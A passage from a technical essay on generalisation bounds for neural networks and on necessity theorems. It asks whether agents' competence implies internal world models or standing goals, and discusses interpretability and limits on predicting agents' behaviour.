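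## What the search for informative generalisation bounds teaches

Learning theorists also spent years with theorems that were true but gave bounds too loose to be informative. They have since found informative bounds for large neural networks, and the compromises this required suggest what might work for necessity theorems.

A *generalisation bound* limits a trained model's error on new examples, given its error on the training examples. Both sets of examples must come from the same source. One simple version depends on how many bits we need to write the model down:

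$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{bits}\cdot\ln 2 + \ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of independent training examples, and $\alpha$ is the chance that an unlucky training set makes the bound false.

If we had chosen the model before seeing any data, the chance of its training error being more than $t$ below its true error would be at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. But training picks the model afterwards, from a huge number of candidates, and some of them will look good by luck. We therefore divide $\alpha$ among the candidates in advance, and give a model whose code is $b$ bits long a share of $\alpha 2^{-b}$. The shares add up to at most $\alpha$, as long as no model's code is the beginning of another's. Setting $e^{-2mt^2}$ equal to a model's share and solving for $t$ gives the square root.

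For a network with a billion 16-bit weights and 1.2 million training images, the square root is about 68. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. If we compress the network to 100,000 bits, the square root falls to about 0.17. The square root is below 1 only if the compressed network takes up less than about 2.9 bits per training image.

### From empty bounds to informative ones

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then added fresh random noise to the weights for every prediction. A weight that tolerates noise can be specified with fewer digits. One network with 471,000 weights could be described in the equivalent of only about 7,400 bits.

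They also trained a network on random labels. It learned the training labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Its error bound was above 1, so the method correctly gave no guarantee.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed a network trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They deleted two thirds of the network's weights and rounded the rest, which gave it an effective size of 350 kilobytes. At that size, the simple formula still gives an error bound above 120 per cent, so they needed a tighter version to get a bound of 96.5 per cent.

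*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reduced the size further, to 46 kilobytes, but the ImageNet bound only fell to 94.1 per cent. By the simple formula, that size accounts for about 33 points of the bound. Most of the rest must come from errors on the training images, because such a small network doesn't fit them well.

For language models, the usual measure of error is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the model's predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half needs one bit per token. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained an informative bound for a heavily compressed version of GPT-2. They treated whole documents as the independent examples. They also mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions, so that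 no token could require an unlimited number of bits. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the original model was far worse than guessing.

A document contains many tokens, so counting tokens as data points makes $m$ much larger. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) does this even though neighbouring tokens depend on each other. For LLaMA2-7B, a publicly available model from Meta, the method only required rounding the weights to 2 bits, and it gave a bound of 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. But the bound is narrower, because it limits the error on fresh next tokens in contexts from the sampled text, not in new contexts.

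Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, also accounted for how much the error varies from token to token. When it varies little, the bound's main term shrinks in proportion to the model's bits per training token rather than to the square root of that figure. In their worked example, the model takes up about 0.11 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) per training token, and the square root of 0.11 is about 0.33.

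All of these bounds apply to altered models. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of the original model instead. It bounds the error of a simpler surrogate model, then adds a limit on how often the two models disagree. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the error bound for a compressed surrogate was 20 per cent, and the limit on disagreement added another 15 points.

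The table compares the bounds with the measured errors. The figures for Finzi and colleagues are approximate, and their error was measured on training text.

| Work | Model | Bound | Measured | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomised digit networks | 16–22% | about 3% | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Compressed ImageNet network | 96.5% | about 40% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Compressed GPT-2 | 12.12 bits | 10.53 bits | 15.62 bits |
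| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Original GPT-2 | 70.76 bits | 4.35 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Finzi and colleagues | Typical language model | 3.8 nats | 2 nats | 11 nats |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Unaltered CIFAR-10 network | 35% | 5.8% | 90% |

The most recent result is the closest to agents. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound how often a model succeeds at tasks. They start from a language model with 4 billion weights and count only the bits needed to describe what further training changed. They first train a large update, then a tiny one to imitate it. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries with up to five turns of interaction, the guaranteed success rate was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured rate and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

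### An informative bound may not explain anything

Dziugaite and Roy could measure their networks' error far more accurately with held-out images than with their bound. Researchers seek such bounds to help explain why networks do well on new examples. Zhou and colleagues describe the bounds as evidence that a property, such as compressibility, is relevant to good performance.

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that bounds based on uniform convergence can't provide this explanation in some cases. *Uniform convergence* means that training error is close to true error for every model in some set at once. The paper constructed problems in which gradient descent, the standard training method, finds models with a true error below a small $\epsilon$. On these problems, any two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least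 $1-\epsilon$, even if the set contains only models that training would produce.

One of their examples is a linear classifier whose inputs combine a clear signal with a lot of noise. The classifier picks up the signal, but it also memorises the noise in its training examples. If we reverse the noise in each of those examples, the classifier gets all of them wrong. The reversed set is just as likely to occur as the original, so a uniform bound has to allow for it. The classifier still gets nearly all new examples right, because their noise is unrelated to the noise it memorised.

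The argument has limits. Uniform convergence might still work if training explicitly penalises large weights, according to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) argues that we can apply uniform convergence to a surrogate and then bound the difference between it and the real model. Bazinet and colleagues' certificates have the same structure. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that uniform convergence can be necessary for a class of problems to be learnable in general, yet fail to explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular problem.

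Compression bounds leave a gap too, because they take the model's compressed size as given and, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, don't explain why it is small. They can also rank models in the wrong order. In the 2024 results, the bound rises from 4.28 bits for the LLaMA2 model with 7 billion weights to more than 6 bits for the one with 70 billion, although the larger model predicts text better.

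A necessity theorem with an informative bound could have the same weakness. It might establish that a robot's policy encodes how often a door opens, even though the robot succeeds at its ordinary tasks by pushing the door until it opens.

### What carries over to necessity theorems

Generalisation bounds concern average error over a stated source of examples, so a classifier may get some images wrong every time and still have a good bound. Theorem 1 allows no such failures. Nayebi's theorems for average failure are therefore a better model for practical work, provided we state the distribution of tasks being averaged over.

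Certifying a modified policy also helps. Suppose an agent makes the right bet 80 per cent of the time, independently on each run. If we run it 21 times and take the majority bet, the result is wrong about once in 1,000 bets. Certifying an altered model was a serious drawback for a compressed GPT-2, because the altered model wrote much worse text. Here it is a minor drawback, because taking a majority adds no information about the environment, so anything the majority's bets reveal must already have been in the original policy. Voting doesn't help if the agent is consistently wrong about the door.

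To certify the original policy, we can follow Bazinet and colleagues. If a program carries out the task after the bet, the original policy's average failure rate is at most the modified policy's rate plus the fraction of bets on which the two differ. We can count those differences without knowing the true odds.

Bounds for language models were better on coarse questions, as they are for transition probabilities. For the compressed GPT-2, the bound on the chance of naming the wrong next token was 96.4 per cent, barely better than guessing. The bound on the chance that the right token was missing from the model's top 100 was 58.3 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for guessing.

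Every generalisation bound should be reported with its baseline, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the bound is informative. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2, just below the 15.62 bits for random guessing. With less calibration data, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is above that baseline.

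Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) calculated the same kind of bound for simple models that predict each token from the previous few. The best of these had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2. Common word pairs alone therefore don't explain GPT-2's bound.

For a world model, a comparable baseline is a model that ignores what the agent does. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes and 10 per cent of pulls. Predicting 20 per cent for both gives an error of 0.1 for each action. At depth 21 and $\delta = 0.1$, Theorem 1 bounds the error at 0.15 for pushing and 0.10 for pulling. The bound for pushing is below the 0.3 error from predicting zero, but the two bounds don't guarantee that the agent knows pushing works better. At depth 101 the bounds are 0.07 and 0.04, which are small enough to guarantee this.

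### What a thousand tasks can certify

Suppose we test a finished agent on 1,000 tasks, drawn independently from a stated distribution. Since we didn't use these tasks to choose the agent, the bound at the start of this section applies with zero bits. At 95 per cent confidence, the true average failure rate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2000}} \approx 0.04$$

above the measured one. This is slightly wider than the earlier figure of 0.03 because it doesn't rely on a normal approximation. If we test 100 modified versions on the same tasks and report the best, the margin grows to about 0.06.

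For agents that rarely fail, a sharper inequality is worth using. If an agent has no failures in 1,000 tasks, the sharper inequality shows that its true failure rate is below 0.003 at the same confidence, while the looser one only certifies a rate of 0.04 from the same result. For Nayebi's threshold bets with ten lotteries, a certified rate of 0.04 guarantees about the same accuracy as always guessing one half, but a rate of 0.003 limits the root-mean-square error to 0.09.

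The tasks must also be sampled independently from whatever we want to generalise to. A thousand bets in one environment support a conclusion only about that environment. If we want to predict performance in new environments and have tested ten environments, the relevant sample size is ten and the margin is about 0.39.

No sample of this kind can certify a worst case. The 20-state environment has 100,000 counting bets. If the agent always fails at one of them, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 99 per cent of the time. We would have to test 95,000 bets to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Even if the agent gets all 1,000 sampled bets right, there could still be about 300 others that it always gets wrong.

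These tests measure the raw failure rate, which is an upper limit on $\delta$ and can be well above it. On the eleven ten-push bets about the sticky door, for example, a perfect agent has a $\delta$ of zero but still fails about 10 per cent of the time on average.

To do better, we need the best achievable rate for each task, which we generally know only in environments we built. In those environments we also know the transition probabilities, so we can compare them with those we recover from the agent's bets. The theorem then adds little to the measurement, much as a generalisation bound adds little to a good test set.

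### No test set for internal structure

Dziugaite and Roy could tell from held-out images that their bounds were about five to seven times too high. Even when bounds were vacuous, engineers could find out whether a classifier worked by trying it on images it hadn't been trained on and counting the mistakes.

We have no equally simple way to check a claim about internal structure. Comparing recovered probabilities with the true ones checks only what we can infer from an agent's choices. We could practise on agents built around an explicit model, as Richens and colleagues did, but we would still need other evidence that a trained network works in the same way.

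## From what a policy reveals to what a network contains

Suppose two robots make perfect bets about the sticky door, which opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The first robot stores the number 0.3 and works out each bet from it. The second stores a list of 5,150 correct answers, one for every counting bet on 1 to 100 pushes.

The recovery algorithm returns the same estimate for both robots because it uses only their choices. But if we change the first robot's stored number to 0.6, about 1,500 of its bets change, all in the direction that suits a door that opens more often, whereas changing one entry in the second robot's list changes only one bet. The stored number causes the first robot's bets. No single part of the second robot holds the door's opening rate, although we can calculate the rate from the list.

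Richens and colleagues claim only what is true of both robots, which is that the policy encodes a world model.

If a network alone determines the policy, its weights must contain this information too, since anyone with the weights could run the network on every bet and calculate the information from its choices. But this is a weak sense of "contain", in which a large number contains its prime factors even though we can't read them off its digits. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of networks, look for a part that holds the information and check that altering it changes the network's choices.

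*Math for AI safety* (2026) moves from the weak claim to the strong one when it argues that an agent that kept succeeding while the mechanisms around it changed "would need a world-model to track which mechanism does what". To track mechanisms this way, the agent would have to use the model. Richens and Everitt's theorem, the formal result behind this remark, shows only that the agent's responses determine an approximate causal model. A long enough list of responses would also determine one, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model.

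### When almost anything counts as a model

Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that two older theorems, the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, define a model so loosely that they provide no evidence that agents need one.

One of Thobani's counterexamples is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The spring is the controller, and the ground under the front wheel is the environment. Higher ground presses harder on the spring, so every height gives a different spring length. Thobani stipulates that the slope halves at each step until the ground is level, which counts as perfect regulation. The ground height then follows a fixed rule, and so does the spring length. The bicycle meets the assumptions of the abstract internal model principle, and the spring meets the principle's definition of a model. But the spring matches the ground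 only because the ground is pressing on it. If we lifted the wheel, we couldn't use the spring to predict the terrain ahead.

We could require a model to keep working when cut off from the environment. Thobani's counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock also contains something that serves as a clock, such as a steady pattern of radiation. If we number the first wave 0, the current wave is high whenever the rock is on the beach at an even-numbered step or on the seabed at an odd-numbered one. Grouped this way, the rock's states alternate exactly as the waves do. But this correspondence plays no part in what the rock does, and we had to know about the waves to find it.

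Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation from the Dovetail fellowship, raised a related complaint about the proof, suggesting that the theorem assumes its conclusion. The author largely agreed, and added that Wonham also claims the assumptions hold for real controllers that work.

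The newer theorems avoid most of these problems. Richens and colleagues use the same algorithm for every agent and environment, and its only source of information about the transition probabilities is the agent's choices. We therefore can't build the answer into the way we group states, as we did with the rock. The robot also places its bet before it touches the door, so the information can't be coming from the door at that moment, as it does with the spring. But the theorems guarantee only that the person who runs the algorithm can use the predictions, while Thobani requires that the agent itself can use them.

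### Why not a lookup table?

A table that lists the action a policy takes for each history and goal would produce the same behaviour as the policy, however good the policy is. So a theorem that makes assumptions only about behaviour can't exclude such a table.

One reply is that the table would be too big. If an agent receives one of ten observations at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories. Even with only two actions, the table needs $10^{20}$ bits for the last step alone. That is about six million times the $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits in a network with a trillion 16-bit weights. An agent that runs on such a network and acts well after every history must be exploiting some regularity in the correct actions.

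That regularity need not be a world model. If the right action depends only on the latest observation, ten entries are enough. The outfielder's gaze rule is also very short and works without predicting where the ball will land. Limited memory favours a model only if storing the model and calculating from it take less space than any other way of getting the choices right. This is plausible for the first robot, which replaces 5,150 answers with one number and a formula.

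Memory also isn't scarce in the small environments where the recovery theorems are easiest to apply. The answers to all 100,000 counting bets in the 20-state example would fit into 12.5 kilobytes. The building with 20 lamps has about $10^{15}$ bets, 60 times as many answers as a trillion weights could store. But if each switch controls only its own lamp, 20 small tables holding 4,000 answers in total are enough.

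Another reply is that filling in the table took either a model or an enormous amount of trial and error. This may be right, but a model used to produce the table need not be part of it. To predict what a finished network will do in a new situation, we need to know what the network contains now.

### Forcing the information through a bottleneck

Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem goes further by assuming that the agent has a particular internal structure. The agent receives data $X$ and keeps only a summary $M$. It then receives more data $Y$, which determine the task, and acts.

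Suppose a courier hears a traffic report each morning that gives some evidence about whether a bridge will be open, and can keep only a short note. At noon the courier learns of an alternative route and its exact chance of working, and has to choose between them. If that chance is 60 per cent, the courier should take the alternative after a report that makes the bridge 50 per cent likely to be open, but the bridge after a report that makes it 70 per cent likely. The courier therefore needs different notes for these two reports. If two reports make the bridge equally likely to be open, the same choice is always best, so the shortest note doesn't distinguish them. When the alternative's chance could be anything, the best note therefore records only the probability that the bridge is open.

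In general, if $S$ is the hidden state that matters, Wentworth proves that $M$ must be equivalent to $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each possible state given the first batch of data. "Equivalent" means that we could translate either one into the other without losing information, so the theorem doesn't determine how the agent writes its note $M$.

The proof requires optimal choices and a summary that contains as little information as possible. It also requires the later tasks to be varied enough that, whenever two batches of data support different probabilities, at least one task calls for different choices. If the courier's alternative always had a 60 per cent chance, a one-bit note would be enough.

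Small mistakes don't ruin the result, at least in this example. Suppose the alternative's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A courier who writes the same note for 40 and 60 per cent can act as if the chance were 50 per cent, which lowers the success rate by only 0.005. A courier whose shortfall never exceeds 0.005 can therefore write the same note for probabilities that are at most 0.2 apart.

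The requirement that the summary be minimal is harder to relax. A courier with plenty of paper could copy out the whole report and not work out a probability until noon. The note would still determine the probability, but only in the weak sense that a number determines its factors, because the courier would still have to calculate it.

This theorem comes closer to a mechanism than the others, because the note is the only route by which the report can affect the choice. But we have to examine how the agent is built to establish that the bottleneck exists. A language model has no such bottleneck within a conversation, since it can access everything in its context window. Its weights are a better candidate, with the training data as $X$ and a prompt as $Y$. In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, the weights amount to about 0.11 nats per training token, while encoding the text takes about 2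 nats per token even with the model's help, so the network can't have stored most of that text word for word. However, ordinary training doesn't push the weights towards the least information needed for the task, and language models do memorise some passages exactly.

### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

One account of language models that people debated in 2026 is a more realistic version of the lookup table. It holds that a language model is a huge collection of shallow *circuits*, which are small pieces of computation that the network has learned, such as one that adds two digits. The circuits are shallow because a network with around a hundred layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. They share weights, and each passage of text activates the ones that fit. They work together because each can take the others' outputs as its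 inputs. This might explain why capable models often seem to try one strategy after another instead of using the details of a failure to design a new plan.

The account includes an admittedly speculative guess that a trillion-weight model holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits. If it held a quadrillion, its weights could store only about one sixtieth of a bit per circuit, so the circuits couldn't all be separate entries in a table. They would have to share most of their parts, and a world model could be one of those shared parts.

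Critics replied that shallow circuits, like logic gates, can be combined into almost any program. A model that reasons in writing can chain many of them together, which the proposal's author concedes is a complication. Later steps can also draw on internal states from earlier ones, so each step can pass on more than the single token it writes. Others pointed out that a world model might consist of many shallow circuits, and that a lot of human skill looks similar.

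Both sides could accept every necessity theorem. They disagree about how much the circuits share. To find out, we would have to change one piece and see how far the effects spread, as we did with the two robots.

### Working backwards from an agent's values

Some experiments look at the estimates an agent uses instead of only at its choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* starts from the relation between the value of an action and the value of the states it leads to:

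$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big].$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the long-run reward from action $a$ in state $s$ when its goal is $g$. The next state $s'$ brings an immediate reward $r_g(s')$ and a future value $V_g(s')$, discounted by $\gamma$. We know everything except the transition probabilities, so each goal gives us one equation for them.

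A single goal may not be enough to determine where an action leads. Suppose an action can lead to three rooms, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If the action's value is 0.5, it might always lead to the middle room, or it might lead to each of the other two half the time. A second goal for which only the middle room has any value would distinguish these cases. In a finite environment with random outcomes, as many goals as states are almost always enough, and if the environment is deterministic, one goal almost always is.

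In practice the method also worked with fewer goals than the theory requires. The researchers trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. The agents' value estimates were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the dynamics recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. A separate planner used the recovered dynamics to reach near-optimal scores on three new goals, including one that required a particular joint speed, although the training rewards had depended only on position. Among networks of different sizes, higher-scoring agents had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between score and model error.

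The values cause the agent's choices here, which is more than we know about a list of bets. But the researchers calculated the transition probabilities and supplied the planner, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent could have used its knowledge this way. The recovered model may also partly reflect the recovery procedure. When several models fit the values, the starting guess affects which one the simplest version of the procedure returns. In a second environment, where a car has to rock its way up a hill, agents trained on position goals and on speed goals yielded models 42 times closer to each other than to the truth, and some of that agreement could come from the procedure.

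In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) instead used small edits to test an agent that played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, without a built-in model of the game. They took situations from 10,000 games, changed one or two details, and checked whether the agent's value estimates changed as the rules would suggest. For example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, so a visible diamond should be worth most when the agent has the pickaxe.

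| Expected result | Situations | How often it held | If values were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe beats the three versions that lack one or both | 3,483 | 96% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe beats the three versions that lack one or both | 6,567 | 88% | 25% |
| Ripe plant beats unripe plant | 1,883 | 99% | 50% |
| Nearby water adds most value when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82% | at most 25% |
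| Nearby cow adds most value when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83% | at most 25% |

These results rule out the simplest shortcut, which is to value any diamond whether or not the agent can collect it. But a network could produce them without modeling the game's dynamics. The diamond situations all came from just before the agent collected one, so a rule that a diamond plus a pickaxe means an imminent reward would be enough. The edits also didn't test whether the agent's actions changed. The policy chooses those actions, and the value estimates serve mainly to train it.

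Naderi and colleagues also found a cruder rule. The agent gets most rewards only once per game, and it seems to judge how many are left from its inventory. In 89 per cent of 10,000 pairs of early and late situations, a late-game inventory lowered the estimated value of both. This rule can override the game's logic, as the agent usually assigns a lower value to a situation with stone if it has the wooden pickaxe needed to collect it.

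### Good predictions without a coherent map

Other networks perform well, but their apparent model of the world turns out to be inaccurate under closer testing. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly 100 per cent of the networks' predicted turns were valid, and they usually found the shortest route. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs looked little like Manhattan. Some streets had physically impossible orientations, and others passed over neighbouring streets. When the researchers introduced detours, the networks' route planning broke down.

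A model's valid next moves are weak evidence that it contains a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is almost certain to be legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead, so Vafa and colleagues check longer sequences. They test whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, and different continuations after routes to different intersections.

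In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a network learns easily after its initial training. They trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, and it did so well even for solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it on a small dataset to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's laws. Its predictions were poor, and the force law that best described them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. In the board game Othello, networks tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same legal moves, even when the boards differed.

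Neither study contradicts the necessity theorems, because the networks were good at a narrower range of tasks than the theorems assume. The taxi networks learned a shortcut that worked on their training tasks, and adding tasks such as detours would rule it out. How we interpret the orbit result depends more on what we mean by a world model. If a world model is just an accurate rule for what happens next, the network had one for undisturbed orbits. It lacked a compact law that it could apply to new questions, but the theorems don't guarantee that a network will have one.

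### Changing the network from inside

Researchers often test for a world model by training a probe on a network's activity, as Yamin and colleagues did. The taxi networks passed such a test, since their activity seemed to encode the current location. But as Vafa and colleagues point out, a probe may recover several different descriptions of the state from the same activity, and it doesn't show which one the network uses.

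Researchers can alter activity in the network and see whether it acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because assuming that an agent responds sensibly to such changes already assumes that it has a causal model. I think the reasoning is circular only if a proof assumes the response, since an experiment can show that the response doesn't occur.

Some evidence of this stronger kind exists for planning. Richens and colleagues cite work by Hou and colleagues (2023) and Bush and colleagues (2025) as signs that agents trained without a model may learn to plan anyway. According to *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Bush's team found evidence that such agents contain models that predict what will happen next, but didn't examine whether only one model fits the evidence or how to extract it.

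The recovery theorems could make such experiments more precise. Suppose a pattern of activity seems to represent the sticky door's opening rate, and we change it from 0.3 to 0.6. On ten-push bets, the robot's switch point should then move from 3 to 6. On deliveries, it should also start choosing the door over a route that works half the time. If the bets change but the deliveries don't, the robot has one mechanism for answering questions about the door and another for using it.

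### Recovering a false model

An agent may act on a model that is wrong. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem for this case, in which they measure the agent's failure rate against its own model of the environment, $\mathcal{M}$, instead of the real one:

$$P_{\mathcal{M}}(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the same algorithm now recovers $\mathcal{M}$ to within the same error bound. If a robot believes that the sticky door opens half the time, it switches its bet on 100 pushes at 50, and the algorithm returns 0.5. The robot doesn't have to plan perfectly, because $\delta$ allows choices that are somewhat worse than optimal given the robot's beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that this requirement is weaker than the one in Savage's representation theorem, where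 the agent must rank all its possible actions.

The variant could help us find an agent's mistaken beliefs, but it can't show that the agent has beliefs, because it assumes that there is a model and that the agent's choices largely agree with it. Finding some model that makes the choices look sensible isn't enough either, because the result of Lu and colleagues guarantees that a false model will do so wherever the agent does badly.

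We can at least check whether one model fits many different choices. A robot that believes the door opens half the time should switch its bet at 5 openings for 10 pushes, 12 for 24 and 50 for 100. If it switches at 5, 7 and 70 instead, no single opening rate explains its bets. But a robot with a list of answers copied from one that holds this belief would also pass the check. To tell the two apart, we would again have to change something inside them.

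## Whether competence could show that a model has goals

The recovery theorems all rely on the agent trying to win the bets we give it. A robot that wrongly believes the sticky door opens half the time is still trying to win them. In Richens and colleagues' definition, the goal is an input to the policy, so success at many goals shows that an agent can do what we ask, but not that it has a *standing goal*, meaning one it pursues regardless of what we ask.

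Theorem 1 does not distinguish a robot that obeys every instruction perfectly and otherwise stands still from a robot with a strong, persistent goal, because both can have a failure rate of zero. The counting bets have no deadline, so the second robot could spend a year collecting batteries between one push of the door and the next without raising its failure rate.

### What "has goals" could mean

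Suppose three robots each find their way out of a maze with no loops. The first keeps its left side against the wall. The second stores a number for every cell, higher for cells nearer the exit, and always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest number. The third stores a map and the location of the exit, and works out a route.

All three robots are *describable as goal-seeking*, because anyone who assumes they want to get out can predict where they end up. Only the second and third have an *internal representation of value that drives action*. If we rewrite the second robot's numbers or the third robot's destination, the robot goes somewhere else. Only the third has a *search procedure over plans*. We can redirect it to any cell by changing one entry, whereas we would have to rewrite many numbers to redirect the second.

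None of these properties amounts to a standing goal. The third robot may have received its destination from us a minute ago.

### Environment, goal and policy

Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to planning and *inverse reinforcement learning*. Planning finds a policy from the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from the environment and a policy, and Theorem 1 finds the environment from the policy and its goals.

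Suppose a robot turns left at a fork. If we know that its charger is on the left and the exit is on the right, the turn suggests that its goal is to charge. If we know that its goal is to charge, the turn suggests that the charger is on the left. If we know neither, we learn very little from the turn. Even when we know two parts of the triad, we usually need several observations to determine the third. Inverse reinforcement learning needs optimal policies from several environments to determine a reward fully, much as Theorem 1 needs many goals.

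If we are wrong about the goal, we will also be wrong about the environment. Suppose a robot knows that the door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, but it enjoys flashing its light as much as a 0.3 increase in its chance of success. On the ten-push bets, it flashes its light to choose "at most 2", even though that side has a 0.383 chance of success and the other has 0.617. It therefore switches to the "at most" side at 2 instead of 3, and if we assume that it cares only about success, we estimate the opening rate as 20 per cent.

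Longer bets show the mismatch, because this robot switches at 28 when it has 100 pushes, and no single belief about the door would make a perfect bettor switch at both 2 out of 10 and 28 out of 100. But a careless robot with no preference for the light might produce the same pattern.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent is rational, or makes only random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy:

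$$\pi = p(R).$$

Even if we know the policy $\pi$ completely, any reward function is compatible with it, because the planner might produce $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given.

They give three extreme explanations that fit every policy. The robot at the fork could want nothing and simply turn left, turning left here could be exactly what it wants, or it could hate turning left but always do what it hates most.

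Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward gives the policy and takes only a short extra program, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The extreme explanations each consist of the policy and a short recipe, so they are close to this minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of a person's wishes and biases to be longer.

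Even the sensible account has a rival of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite wishes and a planner that acts against those wishes. The two accounts predict the same behaviour in every environment, so further observation can't separate them. (All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character.) Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that we can't get from observation.

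A goal-conditioned agent gives us more evidence, because we can set thousands of goals and see which policy follows from each. This lets us rule out a planner that does the opposite of what we assign. To draw conclusions about a standing goal, we must still assume that the agent plans for its own goals as it plans for the goals we assign. This is plausible if it has one general planner, but less so if it learned to follow instructions separately from everything else it does.

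### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make much stronger assumptions than Armstrong and Mindermann do. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a causal world model, that we know its utility function, and that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. They then ask what we can predict about its decisions outside training.

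In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. All of these patients recover with A, and half of them recover with B. We now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in that range.

The training data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond once their blood pressure changed, so treatment A may not be the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one. The AI might believe that they would all recover with B and none with A, in which case it would expect recovery rates of 0.4 with A and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 with B. If it believed the reverse, it would expect 1.0 with A and 0.2 with B. Both beliefs fit everything the AI did and saw in training.

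For this kind of case, the expected advantage of A over B is at least

$$P_A(\text{in range and recovers}) + P_B(\text{in range and doesn't recover}) - 1,$$

which is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$. Swapping the treatments gives $-0.8$, so A's advantage could be anywhere from $-0.4$ to 0.8, and we can't rule out either choice. If the recovery rates in the range stayed the same but more than two thirds of the training patients were in it, the lower limit would be above zero and we could be sure that the AI would not choose B.

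Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are the best possible. Observing the agent in several environments narrows them. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, any decision is consistent with its past behaviour.

We may also be wrong about the utility. Suppose the AI has learned its own notion of health, and we know only that it counts at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as healthy. The lower limits then fall from $-0.4$ and $-0.8$ to $-0.64$ and $-0.82$. If we know nothing about how the AI's notion relates to recovery, both limits fall to $-1$ and are vacuous.

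Richens and Everitt's causal theorem avoids this uncertainty by assuming that the agent makes good decisions in all the changed environments. That assumption makes a necessity theorem strong, but we can't verify it from behaviour in training.

### The agent structure problem

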